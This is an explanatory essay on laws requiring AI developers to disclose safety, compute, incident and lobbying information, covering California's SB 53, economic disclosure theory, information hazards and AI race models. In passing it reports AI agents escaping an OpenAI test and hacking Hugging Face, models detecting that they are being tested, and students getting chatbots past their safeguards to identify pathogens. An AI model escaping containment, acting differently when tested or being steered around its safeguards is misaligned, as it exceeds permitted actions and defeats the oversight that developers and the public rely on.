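# Mandatory disclosure by AI developers: accountability tool or information hazard?

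## Who must tell what to whom, and why it is disputed

In AI policy, mandatory disclosure is a legal duty on AI developers to give specified information to the public, a regulator or another named recipient. Until recently, outsiders learned about the strongest models from what their developers chose to publish. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require developers to disclose some of this information. Supporters expect the duty to hold companies to their safety promises and give early warning of disasters. Opponents fear that it will help attackers, inform rivals or fill websites with useless documents.

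A single published test result can do several of these things at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released a "system card", a document on the testing of its new models o3 and o4-mini. The company wrote that several biology tests indicated its models were close to giving novices real help in making known biological threats. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested, cited the passage as evidence of growing risk. Anyone who reads the passage can ask OpenAI which safeguards followed. A rival learns how far OpenAI has got and, if the card describes the tests closely enough, how to measure its own progress. Someone who wants to make a pathogen learns which model to try. OpenAI published the result voluntarily. The dispute is over whether the law should require such disclosures, in how much detail, and to whom.

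### Models, compute and dangerous capabilities

Frontier models are the most capable members of a class that researchers call foundation models: large systems, costly to build, that a developer trains on a broad body of data and that other people then adapt to many tasks. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and it takes an enormous quantity of arithmetic. Training compute is the total of that arithmetic, counted in single operations, or FLOP. Under SB 53, California's 2025 statute on frontier AI, a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A machine that performed a billion billion operations every second would need about three years to get there. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25, a tenth as much. (Policy papers sometimes gloss FLOP as operations per second, which is a speed.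 Both legal thresholds are totals.)

Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because progress in AI has come mostly from greater resources, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted in its September analysis of SB 53. But compute is still a proxy for danger. The Chinese developer DeepSeek showed with its R1 model that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls over time, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes a less accurate measure of the risk lawmakers chose it to track.

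Dangerous-capability tests assess whether a model could help someone cause mass harm, or cause it unaided. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a July 2025 draft of SB 53 named four such capabilities: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; conducting or assisting a cyberattack; committing serious crimes with little human involvement; and evading the control of the developer or user. Testers may compare a model with human specialists, and in one such comparison OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Developers then compare the results with thresholds in their own safety policies. Google's document for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the model had passed an "early warning" threshold for cyberattacks. The higher "critical" threshold was the point at which a model could cut the cost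 of a high-impact attack to a tenth or less.

Such results are less reliable than they look. Bommasani and colleagues judged the testing methods of the time ad hoc and noted that models can often detect that they are being tested, in which case a reassuring score may mean little. Readers therefore need to know the method as well as the score, but the method is also what rivals and attackers would most like to have.

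### Four kinds of information, three audiences

Current rules require AI companies to disclose information about their safety practices, training compute, incidents in which their models cause or threaten serious harm, and spending on lobbying and elections. This information may go to the public, to a regulator that keeps it confidential, or to vetted outsiders such as auditors and research groups.

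Information about safety practices goes to all three audiences. Large developers in California must publish a frontier AI framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. About every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. Illinois also requires an outside evaluation, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Legislators can change the audience late in the drafting. The July draft of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their assessments of internal use. By September, after industry objected, the bill required developers to send those assessments only to the regulator.

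The amount of compute used to train a model matters most to regulators because it determines which other duties apply. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when a model crosses the compute threshold. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have required operators of large computing clusters to assess whether a customer intended to train a model that the bill covered.

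For incidents, fast reporting matters more than publicity. A California developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public gets an annual summary without company names. In the summer of 2026, after AI agents (programs that pursue a task without step-by-step supervision) escaped an OpenAI test and hacked the company Hugging Face, OpenAI gave access to two vetted research groups, METR and Redwood Research. State officials held that the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, and the San Francisco outlet Mission Local reported that the details came from OpenAI and the two groups. The researchers had agreed not to examine how effectively OpenAI investigated and repaired the failure. Companies can limit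 what the outsiders they invite may see, which is a good argument for writing the terms of access into law.

Lobbying disclosure makes little sense unless it is public, since its purpose is to let voters see who is trying to shape a rule. The September analysis of SB 53 includes a small example, a list of registered positions. It shows Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in support, the trade group Chamber of Progress in opposition, and the California Chamber of Commerce as opposed unless legislators amended the bill. The list does not include any sums of money.

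Bommasani and colleagues argued that policy should often favor disclosure to the public, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are frequently the first to notice a technology's harms and governments have few people to look for them. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt and colleagues divided the recipients differently, into government, industry and civil society. They included other developers, arguing that companies could manage risk better if they knew what their competitors had found.

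### An unusual coalition

Critics of corporate power and people who fear an AI catastrophe often disagree about what is wrong with AI, but both supported California's SB 53. Its registered supporters included the state's labor federation, the service workers' union SEIU California and Tech Oversight California, as well as three organizations that work on catastrophic risk: the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, praised the law in *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) for opening up access to computing power as well as for its safety rules.

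The two camps want different things from the same documents. Unions and consumer groups want to catch a particular firm breaking its word, while those who fear catastrophe want to know how close the danger is and whether anyone is ready. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses developers' safety work for the project AI Lab Watch, observed that Anthropic had no plan for reaching the security that human-level AI would demand by 2026, when its own chief executive was predicting such AI would arrive. Nobody outside the company could have spotted this gap without published plans.

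The best-known joint proposal came from two people who still disagreed about SB 1047. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Dean Ball was then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center. In TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they were unsure whether AI would matter about as much as the word processor or surpass human beings. They argued that the evidence was accumulating inside a few companies that had largely stopped publishing their research, and that an uninformed public could pass foolish laws or fail to pass necessary ones. In the worst case, a system of world-changing power could exist without anyone knowing except its makers and a few senior officials, an imbalance they considered incompatible with republican government.

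Kokotajlo and Ball proposed four measures, each of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment:

- When a developer first observes a major new capability, as its own safety plan defines one, it tells the public that the capability exists, without telling how it got there. A federal institute could make the announcement and withhold the developer's name.
- Developers publish the goals and principles that they train their models to follow, so that users can tell a fault from an intended behavior.
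- Developers publish their safety cases, meaning their arguments for why a model will not cause a catastrophe. They may redact sensitive parts, and no regulator has to approve the argument.
- Employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks get legal protection, on the model of SB 1047.

The anonymity in the first measure shows where the coalition could split. An anonymous announcement that someone has built a model with a dangerous new capability works as a warning, but it doesn't let anyone hold the developer accountable. California's annual incident summary has the same limitation.

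Some developers favor disclosure as well. Anthropic has argued that published frameworks and system cards would give policymakers the evidence to decide whether further regulation is warranted. In its letter supporting SB 53, it also argued that without a common rule, competition could push companies to cut back their existing safety and disclosure programs.

### Security, competition and box-ticking

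The security objection is that true information can do harm when it spreads, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named an information hazard. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described to legislators a classroom exercise at MIT in which students using chatbots got around the safeguards. Within an hour, they had identified four potential pandemic pathogens, along with DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. A reader would want to know which pathogens, suppliers and techniques were involved to judge how alarming this was, but a terrorist would want the same details.

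Confidential reporting does not wholly answer the worry. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups warned that criminals or foreign governments might break into the Office of Emergency Services and take the reports. They quoted the California Report in support, but the same passage also supports disclosure. The California Report advised that developers can safely publish general accounts of risk, and should disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully, after warning those able to fix them. SB 53 comes fairly close to that advice by asking for summaries and allowing redactions for security. The harder cases, such as OpenAI's sentence about biological threats, fall between general accounts and specific vulnerabilities.

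The trade groups also objected on grounds of competition. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets but makes them describe and justify each redaction, and the groups would have preferred no duty to disclose such material at all. Bommasani and colleagues had argued in June that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and that it can give the rest to government in confidence. They also argued that the industry is so opaque that it could disclose much more before facing any real trade-off, citing the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on their public disclosures. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for what developers do to reduce them, and 15% for the effects of models once in use. These low scores show room for improvement, but not that companies could publish the missing information with little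 harm to themselves, since a company tends to withhold whatever would hurt it most to reveal.

Box-ticking is compliance that produces the required document and changes nothing. Industry groups complained that it is a burden, with fines of up to $1 million for what might be a "paperwork error". Some scholars object instead that companies and governments will pursue transparency as a substitute for reform, which they call "transparency washing". SB 53 is open to this criticism because it sets no safety standard. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, and an honest description of a poor method would satisfy that part of the law. Legislative staff also noted that system cards vary so much in depth that some models can look safer than others when they are not. A company that tests thoroughly and reports frankly may look less safe than one that does neither.

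The security and box-ticking objections are hard to satisfy together, because detail makes a document useful to both critics and attackers, and a vague document is of little use to either. Much of the law's complexity, including its redactions, confidential summaries and outside evaluators, comes from attempts to give detail only to the people who can use it well.

### From pledges to statutes

The path to today's laws began in July 2023, when seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made the pledges in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They pledged to report publicly on their systems' capabilities and limitations. In the detailed text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), this commitment covered results on dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly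 disclose", so the security objection was present from the start. The EU enacted its AI Act in 2024, and that September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047. The California Report followed in June 2025, SB 53 in September, New York's RAISE Act in December and Illinois's SB 315 in 2026.

SB 1047 would have required much more than disclosure. Before training a model, developers would have needed safeguards and a way to shut it down. They would also have had to hire independent auditors, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.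 He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on empirical evidence. Companies held much of that evidence, which is a fair argument for disclosure, though Newsom did not make it.

In their California report, Bommasani and colleagues argued that governments that act early on thin evidence may impose useless rules, while those that wait may act too late. They proposed policy that generates evidence, under the motto "trust but verify". They favored trust because developers know their own models best, and verification because companies in other industries had misled the public. Tobacco companies paid for public statements stressing doubt about the harms of smoking after their own research had confirmed them. Exxon publicly called projections of global warming speculative, although its own scientists had forecast it with considerable accuracy.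 Bommasani and colleagues did not accuse AI companies of similar motives. They concluded only that a firm's account of its own product needs an independent check, and so recommended outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harms alongside published documents.

California was slower to require independent verification. The July 2025 amendments to SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but the September version dropped them. Developers in California only have to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. In September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, Newsom signed two more bills setting standards for third-party audits of AI systems, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

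## Theory: when forced disclosure changes what companies do

No law made OpenAI publish its 2025 warning about biological threats. Economists explain such voluntary disclosure with the unraveling argument, set out in Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). When buyers know that a seller has relevant information, they take silence as bad news. Good sellers therefore speak up, which makes the silence of the others look even worse. If this held everywhere, there would be little point in requiring disclosure.

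In Grossman's example, only the seller knows how many apples are in a box that holds up to 100. The seller may say nothing, or say "at least six", but may not lie. A buyer who hears "at least six" concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. A buyer who hears nothing concludes that the box is empty. The seller foresees this and states the true number. The example has no competitor, so the reasoning also applies to new products that only one company sells. Milgrom noted that it applies to a regulated firm trying to persuade a regulator too. In both cases the audience responds to silence with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", and the company does best by disclosing everything.

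### How silence unravels

Suppose AI companies' models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its score and can prove it at no cost. Outsiders reward a company according to the score they believe it has. If every company keeps quiet, outsiders' best guess for each is the average, 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. The remaining companies score between 0 and 50 and average 25, so those above 25 then want to publish too.

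| Round | Scores of companies still silent | Score outsiders assume for them |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 to 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 0 to 25 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0 to 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 0 to 6.25 | about 3.1 |

In a Stanford lecture, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Kevin Smith gives a short proof that the process can't stop partway. It would stop only if the best silent company accepted the silent group's average score. But the best member of a group always scores above the average unless all the members score the same, so only a company at zero has nothing to gain by disclosing.

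Grossman concluded that where disclosure is free and lying is illegal, a law compelling disclosure adds nothing. He also told readers to treat this conclusion with "extreme caution" once disclosure has a cost. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a 2010 survey by David Dranove and Ginger Jin, lists eight assumptions behind the result, and several of them don't hold for AI.

### What disclosure costs

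The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost in 1983. In slides on that paper, *Discretionary Disclosure*, Christina Zhu (2015) describes it as the harm a company suffers when competitors and others make use of what it reveals. Call the cost c, measured in the same points as safety. A company with score x now ends up with x − c if it publishes. If every company below some cut-off T stays silent, outsiders assume that a silent company has the average score of that group, T/2. A company exactly at the cut-off gets the same either way:

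T − c = T/2, so T = 2c.

With a cost of 10, companies that score below 20 stay silent, and outsiders rate them all at 10. A company that scores 18 would end up with 8 if it published, so it stays silent and gets 10. Outsiders can't tell it apart from a company that scores 2, which also gets 10. At a cost of 50 or more, nobody publishes, because even a company that scores 100 would end up with at most 50, which it can get by staying silent.

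The calculation also assumes that outsiders reward every point of safety in full. An AI company's customers have little reason to do so for catastrophic risks, since most of the victims would be other people. If customers reward only a fraction w of each point, the cut-off rises to 2c/w. With a cost of 10 and customers who reward a fifth of each point, the cut-off reaches 100 and every company stays silent. These customers may be as skeptical as Milgrom's and correctly suspect that silence hides bad news, but they buy anyway. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect voluntary disclosure to work worse for catastrophic risk than for speed or price.

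A mandate may still not be worth having. Dranove and Jin report that the economist Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982 that compulsory disclosure is excessive when cost is the only reason for silence. In the example, with a cost of 10 and customers who reward safety in full, the silent companies receive 10 points each before the mandate. Afterward they still receive 10 on average, but each has paid 10 to publish. The mandate has moved rewards from the worse companies to the better ones at considerable expense. It is worthwhile only if the information leads someone to act differently, for example if a company repairs its model or a regulator steps in. Smith adds that when the cost comes from what rivals learn, part of the company's loss may be a gain to society.

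### Companies that have not looked

The argument so far assumes that outsiders know the company has the information. Ronald Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even facts that competitors couldn't use. One of his answers, as Smith presents it, is that some managers have nothing to disclose and can't prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

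Let p be the share of companies that never tested their models. On the same scale, if disclosure costs nothing, companies that did test stay silent when they score below 100√p/(1 + √p). If a quarter of companies have not tested, this cut-off is about 33. Half of the silent companies have then not tested and average 50, while the other half are hiding poor scores that average about 17. Together they average 33, so a company scoring 30 does better by staying silent. Even if only one company in a hundred has not tested, companies that scored below 9 can still hide their results.

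A badly drafted mandate can make this problem worse. When testing costs money, a duty to publish all findings gives a company a reason to find out less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects. Similarly, a developer that must publish every alarming biology result has a reason to run fewer biology tests. The remedy is to require the tests, or at least to make companies state whether they ran them. SB 53 requires a developer to explain *whether* it manages catastrophic risk, so a developer that has not looked for such risk must say so.

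Companies can also choose which results to show. In Milgrom's model, a buyer can absorb only a limited number of facts, and the seller reveals exactly that many, picking the most favorable. The buyer infers that the omitted results are no better than the worst one shown, but doesn't learn how much worse they are, and with catastrophic risk the worst result is the one that matters. *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* (1990) shows that rules restricting a company's choice of what to reveal can, under certain conditions, make disclosures more informative. That favors fixed lists of tests and common formats over a general duty to be open.

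Grossman conceded one more use for a mandate in a footnote. A house can have so many defects that a buyer doesn't know what to ask, and a law can make the seller name the ones that matter. Outsiders are in much the same position with a new AI model. Grossman also warned that broad disclosure duties backfire, because sellers who fear lawsuits disclose so much material that the useful facts get lost.

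These arguments support a mandate where outsiders can't tell what a company knows, or where the people at risk are not its customers. They give much less support to requiring companies to disclose facts that customers already demand and companies can easily prove.

### From a published document to a safer model

Even a well-drafted mandate only produces information. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied 18 American and international disclosure policies and described the "action cycle" through which disclosure changes what companies do. Users must receive the information, understand it and change their behavior. Companies must then notice that change and improve in response.

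*Targeted Transparency in the Information Age* gives medical errors as an example. An expert committee wanted American hospitals to halve them in five years, and recommended that hospitals publicly disclose every error that caused death or serious injury. Patients would choose safer hospitals, and managers who lost patients would reduce errors. The plan fails if patients never see the figures, can't interpret them or have only one hospital nearby, or if managers blame something else for losing patients.

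Almost anyone can read an AI developer's public framework or system card, but California developers summarize the risks of their internal models in confidential reports to the Office of Emergency Services. The effect of those summaries on what developers do depends on whether the office employs people who can judge them.

Understanding a disclosure is harder. Few customers could say what a score on a virology test implies. Insurers are experts in risk, but they set prices from records of past losses, and no such records exist for catastrophes that have never happened. The developer's own staff are by far the best readers because they can compare the published account with what they see at work. An engineer may know, for example, that a promised test never took place.

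Disclosure is most likely to fail at the point where someone has to act on it. Investors can move large sums, but they may want the opposite of what a safety law intends. Milgrom's argument requires everyone to agree on which news is good. If a model comes close to helping novices make a weapon, a regulator will be alarmed, while an investor may conclude that the company has built something powerful. Journalists and outside researchers can embarrass a developer, as Stein-Perlman did over Anthropic's security plans, but they can't force it to act, whereas a regulator can if the statute allows it. SB 53, unlike SB 1047, does not bar the release of dangerous models, so an official who reads a frightening but honest report can't use it to keep the model off the market.

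Fung and colleagues found that disclosure works best when the information enters routines that both the disclosing companies and the people using the information already follow. Business customers come closest to having such routines. A bank that already questions its software suppliers about security can add a question about the developer's framework, and the developer's sales staff will notice if the answer loses them a contract. But a bank mostly cares about leaks and outages, so it would press the developer on those. Dranove and Jin describe a related danger, that companies improve what they must report and cut back on the rest.

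### Documents that nobody reads

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that mandated disclosure regularly fails and that better drafting will not fix it. People mostly don't want to study unfamiliar, complex decisions. Each disclosure contains too much to absorb, and people receive too many in a lifetime to read even the good ones. Lawmakers keep adding more because a disclosure rule costs the public budget almost nothing, offends few people and looks like action. *Full Disclosure* counted 133 such policies from the US federal government alone between 1996 and 2005, according to a review in The American Prospect.

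This seems right as a prediction about people who use chatbots. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider were writing mainly about laypeople, such as patients and borrowers, dealing with specialists, and a frontier AI framework has a different audience. A few dozen capable readers may be enough if some of them are regulators or widely read journalists. Regulators can also use documents that almost nobody reads. The US Federal Trade Commission has brought cases against companies for breaking privacy policies that hardly any customer had opened. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an order from one such case.

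Experts also have limited attention, and system cards can run past a hundred pages. If several developers each publish a few a year, even specialists will start to skim, and developers can again benefit from picking the most flattering facts, as Milgrom's seller does.

### How box-ticking works

People can read a document carefully even when it doesn't describe what an organization actually does. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power studied the spread of auditing through British public life. He argued that auditors had largely stopped examining the work itself and instead examined the organization's system for controlling it, because that system left a paper trail. Organizations responded by building systems that were easy to audit, and the results reassured people.

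*Working Law* (2016), by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, describes how companies can, in effect, help write the standard by which judges assess them when a law is vague. American civil rights law banned employment discrimination without spelling out how employers should comply. Employers responded by creating antidiscrimination policies, special offices and grievance procedures, some effective and some mostly for show. Courts then came to accept the existence of these structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law.

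Frontier AI frameworks could easily follow the same pattern. A developer sets up a safety committee, defines thresholds and records who approved each release. An auditor confirms that the committee met. After some years, regulators may treat a standard-looking framework as proof of reasonable care, even though nobody has shown that the thresholds are set at the right level. Compliance staff copy other companies because that is the safest choice for them, so this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

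Supporters of mandates can reply that courts can enforce a published promise. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and California's attorney general can seek penalties from those that don't. A committee that exists only on paper then becomes a legal risk. But each developer writes its own promises, and enforcement pushes companies toward vague ones, because a company is much easier to penalize for breaking "We will not release a model that scores above this level on this test" than for breaking "we will consider appropriate safeguards." A legislature can counter this by prescribing what a framework must contain.

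It can also send in outside evaluators, as Illinois has done. Power's criticism applies to them too if they only review procedures, so they need to test the models. They also need some independence from the companies that pay them. Dranove and Jin note that after the energy company Enron collapsed, the US Securities and Exchange Commission stopped accounting firms from auditing and advising the same client.

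### Seeing without the power to act

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), media and technology scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued that looking inside a system is not the same as understanding it or being able to govern it. Their objection would hold even if every document were honest and every reader competent. Transparency relies on someone being able to act on what it reveals. Where nobody can, exposure may change nothing, and people who watch misconduct go unpunished may become cynical. California's annual incident summary is open to this criticism because it names no companies.

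The objection is correct about disclosure on its own, but disclosure rarely operates alone for long. Legislators who lack power over a technology can vote to create that power, and disclosure can supply the evidence they need to persuade one another. That was much of the reasoning behind the California Report. Disclosure also strengthens existing powers. A developer that has published a warning about its model will struggle to argue in court, after an attack, that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Its lawyers know this before any attack, so they have reason to ask what the company did about the warning.

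These routes are slow, however. California took a year to go from the veto of SB 1047 to SB 53, and injury lawsuits start only after someone has been hurt. Developers release new models every few months. If a danger could arrive within one or two releases, a warning is most useful to someone who already has the authority to act on it.

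## Theory: when disclosure makes the world less safe

A warning can also reach people who will use it to do harm, and competitors who will respond by taking more risks. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, sorted information hazards into types, five of which fit AI disclosures:

- Data hazards come from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A safety report would create one if it printed the exact prompts that got testers past a model's safeguards.
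- Idea hazards need no details, because merely showing that something is possible can set others to work on it. The bare capability announcements that Kokotajlo and Ball proposed would avoid a data hazard but not an idea hazard.
- Attention hazards can arise from facts that are already public. An attacker has countless options and gains from learning which are the most promising. OpenAI's biology warning created this hazard without containing any recipe.
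- Template hazards arise when people copy a bad example. If a leading developer publishes a weak frontier AI framework, smaller companies may adopt the same thresholds.
- Signaling hazards come from what a message reveals about its sender. Bostrom's example is serious academics who avoid an important subject because it also attracts crackpots. A developer might similarly write less about losing control of its models if frank companies look reckless beside quiet ones.

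Hiding information can also backfire by drawing attention to it. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. SB 53 requires developers to describe their redactions, which likewise shows attackers where the sensitive material is. Attackers could probably have guessed most of this, so the added risk seems small compared with the benefit of keeping developers honest about what they redact.

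Bostrom did not estimate how common these harms are or weigh them against the benefits of openness. His list is useful for checking a draft law for such harms, but it isn't enough to decide whether to pass it.

### Attackers and defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes a test for whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. It appeared after OpenAI delayed releasing its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Critics of the delay borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish a software flaw after giving the maker time to fix it.

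How much a disclosure helps attackers depends on whether they would have found the information anyway and whether they can understand and apply it. Attackers in a "Goldilocks zone" gain the most, because they are skilled enough to use the information but not to discover it. A state weapons laboratory may learn nothing from a system card, and a complete novice may be unable to use it. Chatbots probably widen the zone, since they can explain a technical document to people who couldn't otherwise follow it.

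Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected this defense and asked what a researcher would want the whole field to do. A mandate is a decision for the whole field, so lawmakers can't use that defense either.

Under this test, how much disclosure helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the weakness, how many more people will work on it, whether a good solution exists, and how quickly and cheaply that solution can reach everyone at risk. Disclosure helps defenders a good deal with software, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw, and automatic updates distribute it. It helps much less with locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems building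 by building. Disclosure helps even less in nuclear engineering, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build stronger bunkers.

Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI misuse often resembles the lock problem because it exploits social habits. For example, criminals had used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People identify one another by voice, and a software patch can't change that. Software that detects AI-generated material is of limited help because attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases.

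That conclusion does not directly apply to disclosure laws. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about research papers, code and model weights, whereas the laws mostly require developers to describe their tests and safeguards, and those descriptions are much less useful to an attacker. They also considered only security, and noted separately that openness helps outsiders hold laboratories accountable.

Their questions about solutions are still the right ones for a lawmaker to ask, and the answers depend on how a developer distributes its model. If the model runs only on the company's own servers, the company can fix a weak safeguard for every user at once, and publishing the flaw afterward does little harm. If people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall them, and a description of the flaw stays useful to attackers indefinitely. A law could reasonably set different publication rules for these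 two cases.

### When rivals learn how close they are

Disclosure can also raise the risk of disaster when nobody intends any harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

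Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and µ = 2, and the stronger one has a capability of 1.5. If each team knows only its own capability, the best choice is *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which here is *c*/2. The stronger team therefore chooses *s* = 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%.

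The team stops there because cutting its safety by another 0.01 would gain it nothing. Its rival also puts half its capability into safety, so an extra 0.01 of score beats rivals up to 0.02 more capable, and there is a 1% chance that the rival falls in that range. Winning is worth 0.75, so the expected gain is 0.0075. But the team would have won three times in four anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster 0.01 more likely. This reduces its expected payoff by 0.0075, which cancels the gain.

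Now suppose both teams know both capabilities, and the weaker one is at 1.2. With enmity at its maximum, the weaker team gets nothing from losing, so it is willing to drop every precaution and score 1.2. The leader can match that only by cutting its safety to 0.3, the size of the gap, which raises the risk of disaster to 70%. If the weaker team were at 0.5 or below, the leader could take every precaution and still win, and the risk would be zero. In general, the leader's safety is the gap divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

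Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have gives these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | *e* = 1, µ = 2 | *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues called this pattern "the curse of too much information", since the teams are safest when they know nothing. No disclosure law could create or end that state, because developers test their own models and already know roughly what the models can do. A law can only move developers from the second row to the third. That raises the risk when rivals are bitter and the race depends on skill, and lowers it when rivals are milder and the race depends more on cutting corners.

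The model also assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They used a number *m*, which they called decisiveness, to measure how reliably a lead in score turns into victory:

chance that team 1 wins = 1/(1 + e^(−*m* × lead)),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and not enmity. With *m* = 1, a team 0.3 ahead wins 57% of the time. With *m* = 10, it wins 95% of the time.

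They found that public knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer unless decisiveness (*m*) is high. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, this knowledge starts to make the race more dangerous at *m* = 6, where a team with a lead of 0.3 wins about 86% of the time. Below that point, knowledge mostly helps, because weak teams that know they are far behind stop taking safety risks to catch up. Above it, when enmity is also high, the danger from teams that learn they are close outweighs this benefit.

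Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples are less convincing than their mathematics. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. They treat this as public knowledge of a narrow gap, which spurred the United States to speed up its own program. That same month, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". They treat the missile race as private knowledge of a wide gap, in which the Americans raced because they wrongly thought they were far behind. But the same two governments were competing in closely related technologies at the same time, so it is hard to attribute the different explanations to different gaps. The missile race does suggest that credible disclosure can calm a rival, since by 1961 the Soviet Union had only four of the missiles and the United States had 40.

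It is unclear which case AI resembles. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology builds on an existing one, as new frontier models do. But both theoretical models assume a single winner, whereas AI companies share a market and a small lead rarely ends the contest. Both also leave out the timing of disclosure. Once a company has released a model, rivals can test it themselves, so a system card adds little to what they know about its capability. News of a powerful model that the company uses only internally could change their plans much more. This argument supports California's decision to keep its summaries about internal models confidential.

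Real people seem to respond to their position in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers played a simplified race in which they could choose unsafe development. Their position and their rivals' earlier moves helped explain who chose it, but their measured appetite for risk did not. These analyses were exploratory, and playing a game is very different from running a company, but the results support the basic assumption that companies will take risks because of what others do.

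### Showing restraint

So far the teams have learned only about each other's capabilities. Disclosing precautions can have the opposite effect. In the earlier example, the leader's capability was 1.5 and the rival's was 1.2. If the leader could verify that its rival was keeping a safety level of 0.8, it would know that the rival's score was only 0.4. It could then take every precaution, score 0.5 and still win. The risk of disaster would fall from 70% to zero.

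This reassurance is fragile because once the rival sees that the leader has slowed down, it can cut its own safety to 0.6, score 0.6 and win. A published safety plan therefore reassures competitors only if they can keep checking that the developer follows it, or if breaking it would hurt the developer. SB 53's penalties provide some of that deterrent, but competitors can't rely much on vague promises.

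Disclosing capability can also support restraint when companies can respond to each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modeled two companies that continually choose how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the companies' top speed. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The companies can "pace" by advancing only as fast as safety research does, each ready to race if it catches the other racing.

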